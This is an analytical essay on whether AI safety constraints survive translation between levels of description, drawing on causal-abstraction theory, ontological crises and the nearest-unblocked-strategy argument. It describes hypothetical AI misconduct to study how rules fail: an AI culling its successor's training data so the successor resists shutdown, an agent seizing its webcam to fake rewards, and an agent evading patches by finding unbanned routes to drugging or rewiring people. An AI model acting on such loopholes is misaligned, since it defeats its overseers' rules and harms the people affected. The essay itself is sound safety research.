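# Whether safety constraints survive changes in the level of description of an agent

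## Levels of description and the rules in question

Engineers who build AI systems sometimes want to rule out a kind of act, whatever goal the system is pursuing. Such a rule is called a constraint. Examples are "never manipulate a human" and "never modify your successor", where a successor is an AI system that an existing one helps to build, train or configure. Both rules use everyday words, but the humans and machines they concern can also be described as networks of neurons, tables of numbers, or light and electric charge. Researchers in causal modelling, computer science and ethics disagree about whether a constraint in everyday words still holds when someone describes the same situation in one of those other ways.

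Commercial AI systems already have constraints. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. It relies mostly on principles but keeps some hard constraints. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the example of a ban on helping with bioweapons.

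### One act, three descriptions

Suppose a shopping chatbot falsely tells a tired customer that a discount ends at midnight, and she panics and buys. In the vocabulary we use for people, the chatbot has deceived her and used her fear to get a sale, which most people would call manipulation. A neuroscientist could describe the same event as patterns of neural firing that start in the visual areas of her brain and end in the motor areas that move her finger. A physicist could describe it as light leaving a screen and pressure on a piece of glass. The physicist's account may be complete in its own terms, but the word "deceive" does not appear in it and has no obvious place there.

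The rule about successors raises the same problem. Suppose an AI system sorts training examples for the model that will replace it, and it discards a few hundred in which an assistant accepts being switched off. At the level of programs and their behaviour, the old system has made its replacement more likely to resist shutdown. At the level of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network responds, some of several billion values differ slightly from what they would otherwise have been. At the level of hardware, some memory cells hold more charge and others less.

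In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), the philosopher Christian List defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories through which someone describes or explains the world. Each level lets its users draw some distinctions but not others. One way to make this exact is to sort every possible state of the world into boxes, putting two states in the same box when the level's concepts don't distinguish them. A higher level has coarser boxes. List points out that levels need not form a single ranking. For example, biology and geology may each sit above physics without either sitting above the other. Someone who wants to check a rule "at the lower level" may therefore have to say which lower level.

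Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* defines a level as a finite set of observables, which are features someone has chosen to track for some purpose, each with a stated range of values. A wine taster tracks colour, acidity and fruit, while a buyer of the same bottle tracks maker, vintage and price. Neither list is wrong, but the choice of list determines which questions can be answered, and nobody can tell from the buyer's list that the wine is sour.

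All this applies to the agent as well as to the target of its act, such as the customer's brain or the successor's weights, because the agent is also a physical thing. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes an imaginary agent, Alice, that exchanges bits with its environment over a pair of tapes. Alice can form hypotheses about which bit will arrive next, but not the hypothesis that something will rewrite its program or drop an anvil on its hardware, because in its model of the world only messages pass between agent and environment. Bensinger argues that a real agent needs "bridge hypotheses", which link its own thoughts and perceptions to states of physical parts. An agent that modelled its successor the way Alice models itself might scrupulously avoid sending the successor any forbidden message, yet be unable to recognize that tampering with the successor's memory chips also changes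 it.

### Causal models, interventions and mappings

Much of the argument about levels uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a small example with three variables: air pressure, the reading on a barometer, and whether a storm occurs. With P for pressure in hectopascals, B for the reading and S for the storm, and with a made-up threshold, the equations could be:

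B = P

S = 1 if P is below 1000, and 0 otherwise

The value of P comes from outside the model. Since pressure drives both of the other variables, a low reading is a good sign of a storm. Suppose somebody turns the needle to 980 while the pressure stays at 1020. This is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides the variable's own equation, so B = 980 replaces B = P. The equation for the storm is unchanged and P is still 1020, so S = 0. Lowering the pressure itself to 980 would have moved the needle and brought the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) likewise defines an intervention in general as overriding the equation for the chosen variable and leaving every other equation alone.

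An agent's act is an intervention on its surroundings, and one can read a constraint as a list of interventions that the agent must not make. But the list uses the variables of one particular model. A psychologist's model may include the variable "what the customer believes about the discount", but a model of her neurons does not. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from the same contrast between a model of neurons and a model of beliefs, desires and intentions. They ask when the higher-level model is a faithful abstraction of the lower-level one, meaning roughly that it predicts the same results for every permitted intervention.

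Any such comparison needs a mapping between levels, a function that assigns a higher-level state to each lower-level state. In Floridi's example, a traffic light has a wavelength at the lower level, which is a positive number, and a colour at the higher level, which is red, amber or green. Each colour covers a band of wavelengths, so anyone who knows the wavelength can work out the colour, but not the other way round. List also requires every higher-level state to have at least one lower-level state that realises it. Such a mapping is easy to write down for traffic lights, but nobody has a complete one from neurons to beliefs, or from a network's weights to what the network is disposed to do.

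### Four ways a rule can fail

A constraint can come apart between levels in at least four ways.

An *uncovered act* is a lower-level act that has no description in the terms of the rule. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. Their higher-level model drops the individual voters and keeps each group's total and the winner. This works as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. If someone instead fixes voter 3's vote at "yes", it is unclear which group-level intervention that would be. It does not set the group's total, since the other 32 members still vote as they would have, and it is not the same as leaving the group alone. A rule against fixing a group's vote therefore neither allows nor forbids bribing voter 3. In Floridi's example, an observer of a chess game can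 see only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves up its own column appears not to move, so a referee with the same view could not enforce a rule against moving it.

A *divided concept* is one that splits into several on closer inspection, leaving unclear which of them the rule meant. Three colours are enough to describe a traffic light in Rome, Floridi notes, but lights in Oxford show red and amber together for part of the cycle, so a description there needs a fourth value. A driver who learned "never set off on red" in Rome now faces both red alone and red with amber. British law requires drivers to stop at both, but someone had to decide that because the original rule didn't specify whether "red" included red with amber.

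In a *divided act*, someone carries out a forbidden act as a series of individually permitted steps. For example, suppose a hotel forbids its receptionist to reveal a guest's room number. The receptionist tells a caller that the guest is staying on the third floor, and later tells the same caller that only one room on that floor is occupied, number 312. Both remarks pass if the hotel checks each one separately against a rule about linking guests to room numbers, but a manager who hears the whole call will recognise that together they reveal the guest's room.

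In a *disputed mapping*, the verdict depends on which mapping between levels is used. Take the 99 voters again, and suppose that the mayor has promised never to act against the will of the town. In two of the three groups, 17 of the 33 members vote for a new road, and in the third group nobody does. The road wins by two to one if groups are counted, but loses by 65 votes to 34 if individual voters are counted. Both methods give a result for every possible set of ballots, and the ballots themselves don't determine which method to use.

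The number of agents in a system can be disputed in the same way. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, analyse the actor-critic, a common design for systems that learn from reward. The actor picks actions that score well on the critic's predictions, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the reward received. Neither component aims at the reward, yet by their analysis a model with one agent that does aim at it is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model. If a rule forbids agents from reshaping one another's behaviour, the critic in the two-agent model breaks it whenever it updates the predictions that steer the actor. In the one-agent model, the same update is part of the agent's own learning, so the rule doesn't apply.

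Real cases will not always fit under just one of the four names. Someone could reasonably call "the will of the town" a divided concept rather than a disputed mapping. So far as the two can be separated, a concept divides when new detail turns up that the rule's author had not considered, whereas a mapping can be disputed even when everyone has had all the detail from the start.

### An early attempt

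One of the first serious attempts to give a program a constraint showed the problem on a small scale. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, from 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how to build a similar rule into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In one of their scenarios, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

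Their remedy was a condition called dont-disturb. To protect files that have no backup, the user writes:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file))

For every f, the agent must not make it false that f is on the backup tape or still exists as a file. Formally, every instance of the condition that holds in the initial state must still hold after each action in the plan. The agent does not have to repair breaches that existed before it began. Two dont-disturb conditions can therefore never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

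The planner checks each action against the condition before adding it. Deleting paper.tex means it is no longer a file, which violates the condition unless a copy is on tape. Weld and Etzioni list four possible responses. The planner can ignore the violation if the effect already held at the start, but here the file existed. If the effect occurs only under certain circumstances, the planner can prevent them, but deletion is unconditional. The remaining options are to archive the file first or refuse to use the action. The condition outranks the user's orders, so the agent should decline the job if the only way to free the space is to destroy unarchived work.

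This guarantee holds within the planner's own vocabulary. It even covers some acts split into steps, because the comparison runs after every step, and a deletion spread over ten steps violates the condition as soon as the file ceases to exist. But Weld and Etzioni had to require that each action's description list every predicate (a property or relation in the planner's language) that the action changes. They called this requirement unpalatable, though standard in planning research at the time. The planner could also protect only what its vocabulary named. If the agent overwrites the contents of paper.tex with blanks instead of deleting the file, "isa(paper.tex, file)" is still true and the condition is satisfied, even though the work is gone. The planner also assumed that its information about the initial state was complete and correct, and that only the agent's own actions changed the world.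 Weld and Etzioni offered their formalism as an illustration and ended with open questions, of which they considered how to weaken those assumptions the most important.

Designers have since taken different approaches. Roboticists can place constraints at several levels at once, with rules against certain goals in the high-level planner and collision avoidance in the low-level controllers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends this layered approach for AI models such as those behind chatbots. It warns, however, that the components of these models rarely come with explicit assumptions about how safety properties combine across layers, so a guarantee at one level may fail unnoticed at another. Anthropic has relied more on the model's understanding. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models must be able to apply broad principles,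 and not just follow specific rules mechanically, if they are to use good judgement in new situations.

Researchers hold four views on whether rules such as "never manipulate a human" can hold across levels of description. Some expect rules stated in everyday concepts to fail, because a capable enough agent will eventually find acts that the concepts do not cover. Others argue that a rule survives the move to a lower level if the higher-level model is a faithful abstraction of the lower-level one. A third group hopes that the concepts themselves will carry over, because good concepts pick out structure that any competent observer would find at either level. A fourth group would apply the rule to what the agent is trying to bring about, so that an attempt to deceive breaks the rule whatever physical means the agent uses.

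## The view that rules written in everyday concepts will fail

Most of the pessimists about everyday concepts worked at or had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote more about goals than about constraints. They asked what happens to a goal when the agent pursuing it changes its ontology, the set of things and properties that make up its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose task is to keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms at all, and it can no longer tell which states of the world are desirable. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology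 Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, compares it to a devout Christian who helps the poor out of religious duty and then loses her faith. She may still want to help them, but she has to find a new basis for that goal.

The constraint "Never manipulate a human" restricts an agent only if the agent's current model contains something that counts as a human and something that counts as manipulation.

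### The diamond maximizer

The standard illustration is a machine for making diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website that Yudkowsky set up to explain AI safety research, asks how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Ontology identification means getting such an agent to keep pursuing the same facts in the outside world as its picture of that world changes. Diamond is a deliberately easy goal to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so a failure can't be blamed on a vague word like "happiness".

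AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into the observations and rewards it receives, and picks the actions that lead to the most reward. Replacing "reward" with "diamonds" would not give an agent that maximizes diamonds, because AIXI treats the programs as black boxes. One of them might contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the last atom, but nobody knows its format, so nobody can write code that counts the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't work either, since it could take control of its webcam and show itself the pictures.

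Arbital therefore describes a modified agent, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent considers only hypotheses in which the universe is an arrangement of classical atoms. Its model represents each atom as a token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers can now easily define the amount of diamond as the number of type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens. The agent assigns each possible universe a probability and updates it with new observations. For each available action, it calculates how much diamond each universe would contain afterwards, then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average.

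Then it learns the results of some quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes our universe directly, and it has no way to add one that does. The simplest atomic universe that still fits the data contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic will try to maximize diamond outside the simulation, in the universe that contains the computer. Arbital does not predict what this would look like in practice.

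One can also attribute the failure to the agent's values. An agent that gives universes made of quarks zero probability behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but assigns all such universes the same value. Suppose the second agent is 99.9 per cent sure that atoms have parts, and counts diamonds only if their atoms are fundamental. Plan A would produce a thousand tonnes of diamond if atoms have parts, and one tonne if they don't. Plan B would produce nothing if atoms have parts, and two tonnes if they don't. By the agent's count, plan A is worth 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 tonnes and plan B is worth 0.002. It therefore chooses plan B, which will almost certainly produce no diamonds.

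AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. Its beliefs and its goal share one fixed ontology, which it never abandons, so its original utility function still gives a number for every universe it can conceive of. New physics therefore need not leave an agent paralysed. The programmers still have a problem, though, because the function no longer tracks what they meant by "diamond".

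When a goal refers to nothing real, the agent pursues improbable worlds. A constraint with the same flaw may be worse, because it forbids nothing. If AIXI-atomic also had a rule against harming humans, and the rule defined humans as bodies made of fundamental atoms, then nobody in our world would count as human, and the agent could do anything to us without breaking the rule.

All this depends on a discovery in fundamental physics, and those are rare. According to Arbital, trouble is likely much sooner. A realistic agent would use different levels of description for different tasks, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would also keep finding more efficient ways to represent familiar things. Any such change could break a goal or rule tied to the old representation, even without a discovery in physics.

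### Rebinding

It seems obvious that the agent, once it learns nuclear physics, should decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and count those nuclei instead. Arbital calls this step rebinding, which means working out what an old concept refers to once the ontology has changed. Yudkowsky, who wrote the Arbital page, reported that nobody at the time had a formula that would produce this commonsense result, or even a candidate for one.

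A programmer who writes the formula in advance doesn't know what the new model will look like, but could describe the object instead of pointing to its place in the model. A program could then search each new model for things made of six of one part, six of another and six of a third that bond with four similar things in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) develops a version of this idea. Its agent spends an initial period learning a model of its environment, then switches to a mature utility function that picks out a variable in the learned model by description. The paper proves, in a toy case, that such an agent will not tamper with its own observations to raise its score. For a goal like "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", however, the agent must find John Smith and his health in whatever model it has learned,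 and the paper notes that a description may match no variable.

Arbital considers two other approaches. The agent could define diamonds as whatever causes the pictures that humans have labelled "diamond", provided its model is transparent enough for someone to trace causes in it. Or it could ask its programmers whenever it is unsure. The second approach has the same problem, because the agent needs a concept of "programmer" to know whom to ask. If it thinks of programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it won't find any.

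A commenter on Arbital's page makes the damaging reply that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is can teach it again under the new physics, and that its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably shift along with its other beliefs. In the commenter's view, the problem arises because the example leads people to write a model of the world by hand and specify where the diamonds are. The commenter still grants that it is hard to get agents to care about things in the real world. The reply is stronger now that AI systems learn their concepts from data. But relearning a word from examples settles how it applies in typical cases, and a change of ontology also produces cases that no example covered.

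### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc had already proposed a way to carry a goal from one model to another when the models are very small. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state.

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The procedure looks for a function φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. It is a mapping between levels, except that it may give probabilities instead of a single answer. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

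U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t), summed over the old states t

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a function in the opposite direction, written ψ here, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Someone should be able to start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. With T for the table of transitions under action x, and A for the table of observations, the procedure minimizes

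Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another and is zero when they are identical.

His example is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random values, improved them step by step, and gave this as the best result of ten runs:

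| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect, but the translation between the models is imperfect in the middle. A step right from new square 2 takes the agent to new square 3. In the old model, this step goes from square 2 to square 3, but ψ maps old square 3 back to new square 3 with probability only 0.283, and to new square 4 with probability 0.715. The divergence for this step is ln(1/0.283), or about 1.26. A step right from new square 4 translates perfectly.

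The example works because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, which the agent can recognize in either model. If the goal is replaced with the constraint "never stand on square 2", the same φ makes new square 2 fully forbidden and new square 3 about half forbidden. A goal can include a value of one half, but a ban must either apply to a square or not, and the two models don't determine whether this one applies to new square 3. The program also found several local optima, so a different run could have returned a different mapping.

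De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. It also requires both models to be written out in full, with the same sensors and actions. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) draws the main lesson that small changes in an ontology should change the goal only slightly, and adds that much work remains to determine which changes are harmless.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The diamond maximizer can face a problem like that of the corridor's middle square. Once it knows about neutrons, it can see that some carbon nuclei have eight of them instead of the usual six. These carbon-14 atoms form the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but are heavier. The agent may know every physical fact about carbon-14 and still have no way to decide whether a diamond made of it counts, because the old goal never distinguished the two kinds of carbon.

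Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People learned to value whole human minds, then discovered that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of these parts, including planning and empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. People could agree on the anatomy and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has therefore decided whether chimpanzees are people, perhaps without noticing. This is the divided concept from the previous section, and it is why Yudkowsky regards rebinding as partly a value judgement.

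This limits what an automatic procedure could achieve. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* discusses a program that learns to translate a machine's concepts into ours from a narrow set of factual answers. Work on eliciting latent knowledge has the same aim. If a correct translation depends on human values and the answers contained none, the information about values must have come from somewhere else. One reply is that it came from assuming that a true boundary exists. That assumption is doubtful for carbon-14, but a translator that handled the clear cases and flagged the rest would still be useful.

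*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the argument to present-day AI. Developers might train a system to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning, but the concept splits once systems can produce clear explanations that are false. "Consent" splits similarly when a user agrees to something because of an artificial relationship with the system. The paper argues that retraining cannot repair this because people express the new preference data in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people coin new terms, and the paper names the new category "manipulated consent through synthetic relationships". However, retraining can come too late, because somebody has to notice the split first.

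These examples also differ from carbon-14 in that nobody has moved to a lower level of description. Pärnpuu separates changes of granularity, where a model gains or loses detail, from changes of context, where the circumstances change but the level of detail doesn't. He argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. If he is right, a method that carries a rule from minds to neurons might not help with a rule about "consent", and the failure of one method would not show that all the problems are unsolvable.

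### Do values have to concern the lowest level?

AIXI-atomic ran into problems because its programmers defined its goal in terms of what they believed were the universe's basic constituents. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that they didn't need to. He rejects a view he calls reductive utility, which treats a possible world as a complete physical configuration and an agent's values as a computable function of such worlds. On that view, an agent that values beauty must be able to detect it from a description of the world in terms of quarks.

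Demski starts from what the agent can think about. In a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, values attach to events, such as "there is a diamond in this ring", and nobody has to specify a complete world underneath. Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The main requirement is coherence. If an event E divides into E₁ and E₂, its value must be the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

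V(E) = [P(E₁) × V(E₁) + P(E₂) × V(E₂)] / P(E)

An agent like this could discover quarks and still value diamonds. The discovery adds new events without removing the old ones, so it does not lead to the AIXI-atomic disaster.

Carbon-14 is still a problem. Suppose the agent values a diamond at 10, and then learns that nine diamonds in ten are ordinary carbon and the tenth is carbon-14. It could value both sorts at 10, or it could value ordinary diamonds at 11 and carbon-14 diamonds at 1, because the average is still 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. Both assignments are coherent and fit the formula equally well.

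A review posted below Demski's essay agrees that the problem of ontology is real but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their values. The levels also have to constrain each other somehow. *How do low level hypotheses constrain high level ones?* illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle about a diamond that has vanished from a museum. Alice and Bob play a cooperative game in which they look for the shortest explanation that fits the data. Bob suggests that one of four known thieves took the diamond, while Alice suggests that it stopped existing, which is shorter. Bob then adds every physics experiment ever done to the data. Alice answers that the standard model of physics explains all of them, and the diamond stopped existing. Bob's best reply is the standard model plus "thief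 3 took it", which is longer. An unlimited reasoner could presumably work out what physics implies about the museum, but Alice and Bob can't, so physics doesn't help them rule out her story. Similarly, an agent could accept an accurate account of neurons and still hold beliefs about people that don't fit it.

The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021 (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lets the ontology of physical states differ between hypotheses but keeps a set of computations fixed. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which of these computations the physical universe is running. Values can then be defined over computations, whatever the universe is made of. The reviewer counts this as a solution with caveats, so Arbital's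 remark that nobody had a candidate formula is out of date. The main caveat is a monotonicity principle, roughly that running an extra computation can never make things worse by the agent's own values. This is an awkward basis for a constraint, because a constraint is meant to keep something from happening.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Besides failing when an agent learns something new, a rule can fail because it blocks the agent's way to its goal and the agent looks for another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern. If programmers penalize an agent's best plan, its next choice will often be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty.

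Arbital's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. If heroin originally scored 90, cocaine 88 and jokes 10 (made-up numbers), the penalty lowers heroin to −10 and leaves cocaine with the highest score. The programmers penalize every drug on the official schedule, so the AI plans to invent a new one. They penalize forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more patch it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and all seems well. Later, when the programmers can no longer edit it, it considers altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own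 opiates.

Replacing the penalties with absolute bans would not help, because the AI finds plans that the wording doesn't cover and so never incurs a penalty. The last plan involves no drug, no dealer and no persuasion, so no patch covers it, though at the level of brain chemistry it closely resembles the first thing the programmers banned. Weld and Etzioni's file-protecting planner had a similar gap, since it could blank a document without deleting it.

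The argument depends on three conditions. First, the agent must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that it still has a reason to look for similar plans after one is blocked. Second, the domain must contain too many similar plans for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square leaves no loophole, because anyone can check that no other square is almost the centre. Third, the programmers must lack an exact statement of what they want. Chess programs don't need endless patches against bad moves, because the rules define checkmate exactly.

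A rule against anything "weird and harmful" would be enough only for an agent that already had the full concept of "harmful". Arbital illustrates the problem with the word "poisonous". Human biology determines which molecules the word covers, and that set has an extremely complicated shape. Words for human values compress a great deal in the same way. An agent without the full concept of "harmful" would need a great many examples and would probably still miss some dimension that nobody thought to vary in them.

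*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could learn from sample patches how to write the rest, and so arrive at a rule like "Don't imprison small children" without being told. The danger is that the AI learns to manipulate the human who supplies the patches. A comment there mentions an early real case. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found new strategies in a naval wargame after the organizers changed the rules.

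Paul, a commenter on Arbital's page, accepts most of the argument but draws a different conclusion. He thinks maximizing a goal while excluding a list of bad methods looks hopeless, so he expects sensible engineers to build something else, such as an agent that does what its overseers would approve of. The page's author replies that such agents will probably turn out to maximize something too. Neither could point to a finished design, and they ultimately disagree about how hard future systems will search for plans.

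Arbital recommends permitting a limited set of well-understood actions instead of forbidding bad ones. Permissions are also written in words whose meanings can split. But a list of permissions blocks any act that the agent's vocabulary can't describe, whereas a list of bans allows it.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, treats the change less dramatically. He calls it "model splintering" and thinks it happens all the time, by degrees, as an agent moves from one imperfect model to another. *CoinRun* (2023) defines it as a change in conditions so large that once-valid definitions and concepts stop being valid. An agent needs to get from its present model to the next one and notice when the step is risky, which doesn't require a definition of "carbon" or "human" that would hold in every possible universe.

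Suppose a robot has learned to pick ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse where every ripe one is red and soft. Its training fits "pick the red ones" and "pick the soft ones" equally well. If the next greenhouse also contains only soft red tomatoes and hard green ones, both readings pick out the same tomatoes and the robot can carry on, however many new features it has learned to detect. If it finds a hard red tomato, the readings conflict and the concept has splintered. Armstrong proposes that an agent watch for such conflicts and ask a human or act more cautiously when it finds one. For a constraint, the cautious policy would be to avoid any act that some reasonable reading of the rule forbids. In the five-square corridor, the agent would have to avoid the middle square.

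The next step is to extend a concept past the point where it splintered. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) calls this "concept extrapolation" and considers continual retraining essential to it. *CoinRun* describes a proprietary algorithm, ACE, that combines unlabelled data from the new setting with diversification, which means training several models and choosing the most appropriate one.

This improves on waiting for a formula because it turns some silent failures into questions for a human. It works only when the agent's model includes the feature on which the readings differ, so a robot that cannot feel hardness will never notice that a red tomato is hard. An agent that searches over plans makes the problem worse, because it may settle on plans that its own checks fail to flag. It is also unclear which readings to compare. "Pick the red ones, except the one by the door" fits the training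 data perfectly too, and if readings like that count, every concept splits into competing readings at every step. Armstrong compares only simple, natural readings, which presupposes an account of what makes a concept natural. The theory of natural latents tries to give one.

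## The view that a rule survives if the higher level is a faithful abstraction

Researchers in causal modelling have a partial answer to pessimists about everyday concepts, who point to lower-level acts that the words of a rule don't cover. The researchers have worked out the conditions for lower-level acts to have higher-level counterparts, so anyone with a pair of models can check whether the pair meets them. If it does, a rule that holds at the higher level should hold at the lower one too.

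On this view, a rule that forbids certain higher-level acts survives if every lower-level act open to the agent maps to one higher-level act with matching effects, because the rule then covers everything the agent can do. A supervisor can translate each act the agent proposes, compare it with the forbidden ones, and block it if it matches. Rules about outcomes survive for a similar reason. If none of the permitted acts leads to a bad outcome in the higher-level model, their lower-level versions don't lead to one either.

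Most of the people who developed the mathematics wanted to know when a scientist may replace a detailed model with a simpler one. Scientists don't usually have to worry that someone is searching for the places where the two models disagree.

### Two routes to the same result

Call the lower-level model L and the higher-level model H. Write L(u, i) for the state that L ends up in after intervention i, given background conditions u, which are whatever the model takes as fixed from outside. Three mappings connect the models: τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and τ′ translates background conditions. For models without chance, H is consistent with L if

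τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ′(u), ω(i))

for every u and every intervention i under consideration. On the left, someone intervenes in the detailed model, waits for the result and translates it. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the simpler model. Both routes have to end in the same place.

In an example from *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023), the lower level distinguishes aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg, while the higher level records only whether a patient took aspirin. The higher level is a faithful abstraction only if all four doses have the same effect on the patient. If 300 mg leaves her headache unchanged and 600 mg cures it, no single prediction for "took aspirin" can be right for both doses. Statisticians often make the same assumption when they analyse trials, namely that a treatment does not come in different versions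 with different outcomes.

The mapping in this example is undefined for a dose of 60 grams. Ibeling and Icard allow such gaps, but most definitions are stricter. Zennaro (2022) writes in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* that every earlier proposal required the mapping to cover all lower-level outcomes, however unlikely. He notes that one could drop this requirement to describe a system within its normal range and ignore the extremes. That may suit a scientist, but it is a poor choice for a constraint, because an agent that searches for new ways to reach its goal may well end up at the extremes.

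### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

A higher-level model can easily satisfy the consistency condition without being a faithful abstraction, and much of the later work tightens the condition to rule out such cases. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced the original version, called an *exact transformation*. It applies to probabilistic models and requires the two routes to give the same probability distribution over higher-level states. The paper uses it for three kinds of simplification: leaving variables out, merging many small variables into a few large ones, and replacing a process that unfolds over time with the equilibrium it settles into.

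Beckers and Halpern showed that this definition is too permissive. Take any two models, even unrelated ones, such as a model of the weather and a model of a chess game. Suppose the only intervention considered is to do nothing, and the background conditions in each model are certain. Each model then ends up in exactly one state. If τ maps every state of the weather model to the final chess position, the chess model is an exact transformation of the weather model. A similar map works in the other direction. The definition compares two models only in situations that the chosen interventions and likely conditions bring about, so it compares very little when there are few such situations.

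Their first repair requires consistency for every probability distribution over the background conditions, which rules out the weather and the chess game. But a model with a causal link can still be matched to one without it. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, while the switch and lamp are unrelated in another. Suppose also that we allow only interventions on the switch in the first model, and only interventions that set both switch and lamp to the same position in the second. If ω pairs "turn on the switch" with "turn on the switch and the lamp", the results always agree.

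The problem arises because the modeller was free to choose ω. In what Beckers and Halpern call an *abstraction*, τ alone determines ω. Translating a lower-level intervention means applying τ to every lower-level state in which the chosen variables have their new values. If the result is exactly the set of higher-level states in which certain variables have certain values and the other variables can take any value, the intervention translates to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation. In an abstraction, every higher-level state must also correspond to at least one lower-level state, so the higher level can't contain details with no basis in the lower level.

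The modeller can still choose which interventions to compare. A *strong abstraction* also removes that choice. It must be consistent for every lower-level intervention that has a translation, and every higher-level intervention must be the translation of some lower-level one.

An example from mechanics shows what this rules out. The lower level records an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the higher level records its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If someone sets only the mass, velocity and height are still free, so both energies could still take any value, and the definition translates the change as "no intervention". Yet if the object is moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, changing its mass from 1 kg to 2 kg raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule and its potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62 joules. Both energies have doubled without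 any intervention at the higher level, so the energy model is not a strong abstraction. It still counts as an ordinary one if the modeller considers only interventions that set all three variables together.

A supervisor enforcing the rule "never interfere with the object's energy" would be worse off here than with an act that has no translation, because the supervisor gets a definite but false answer. A missing translation would at least show that something is wrong.

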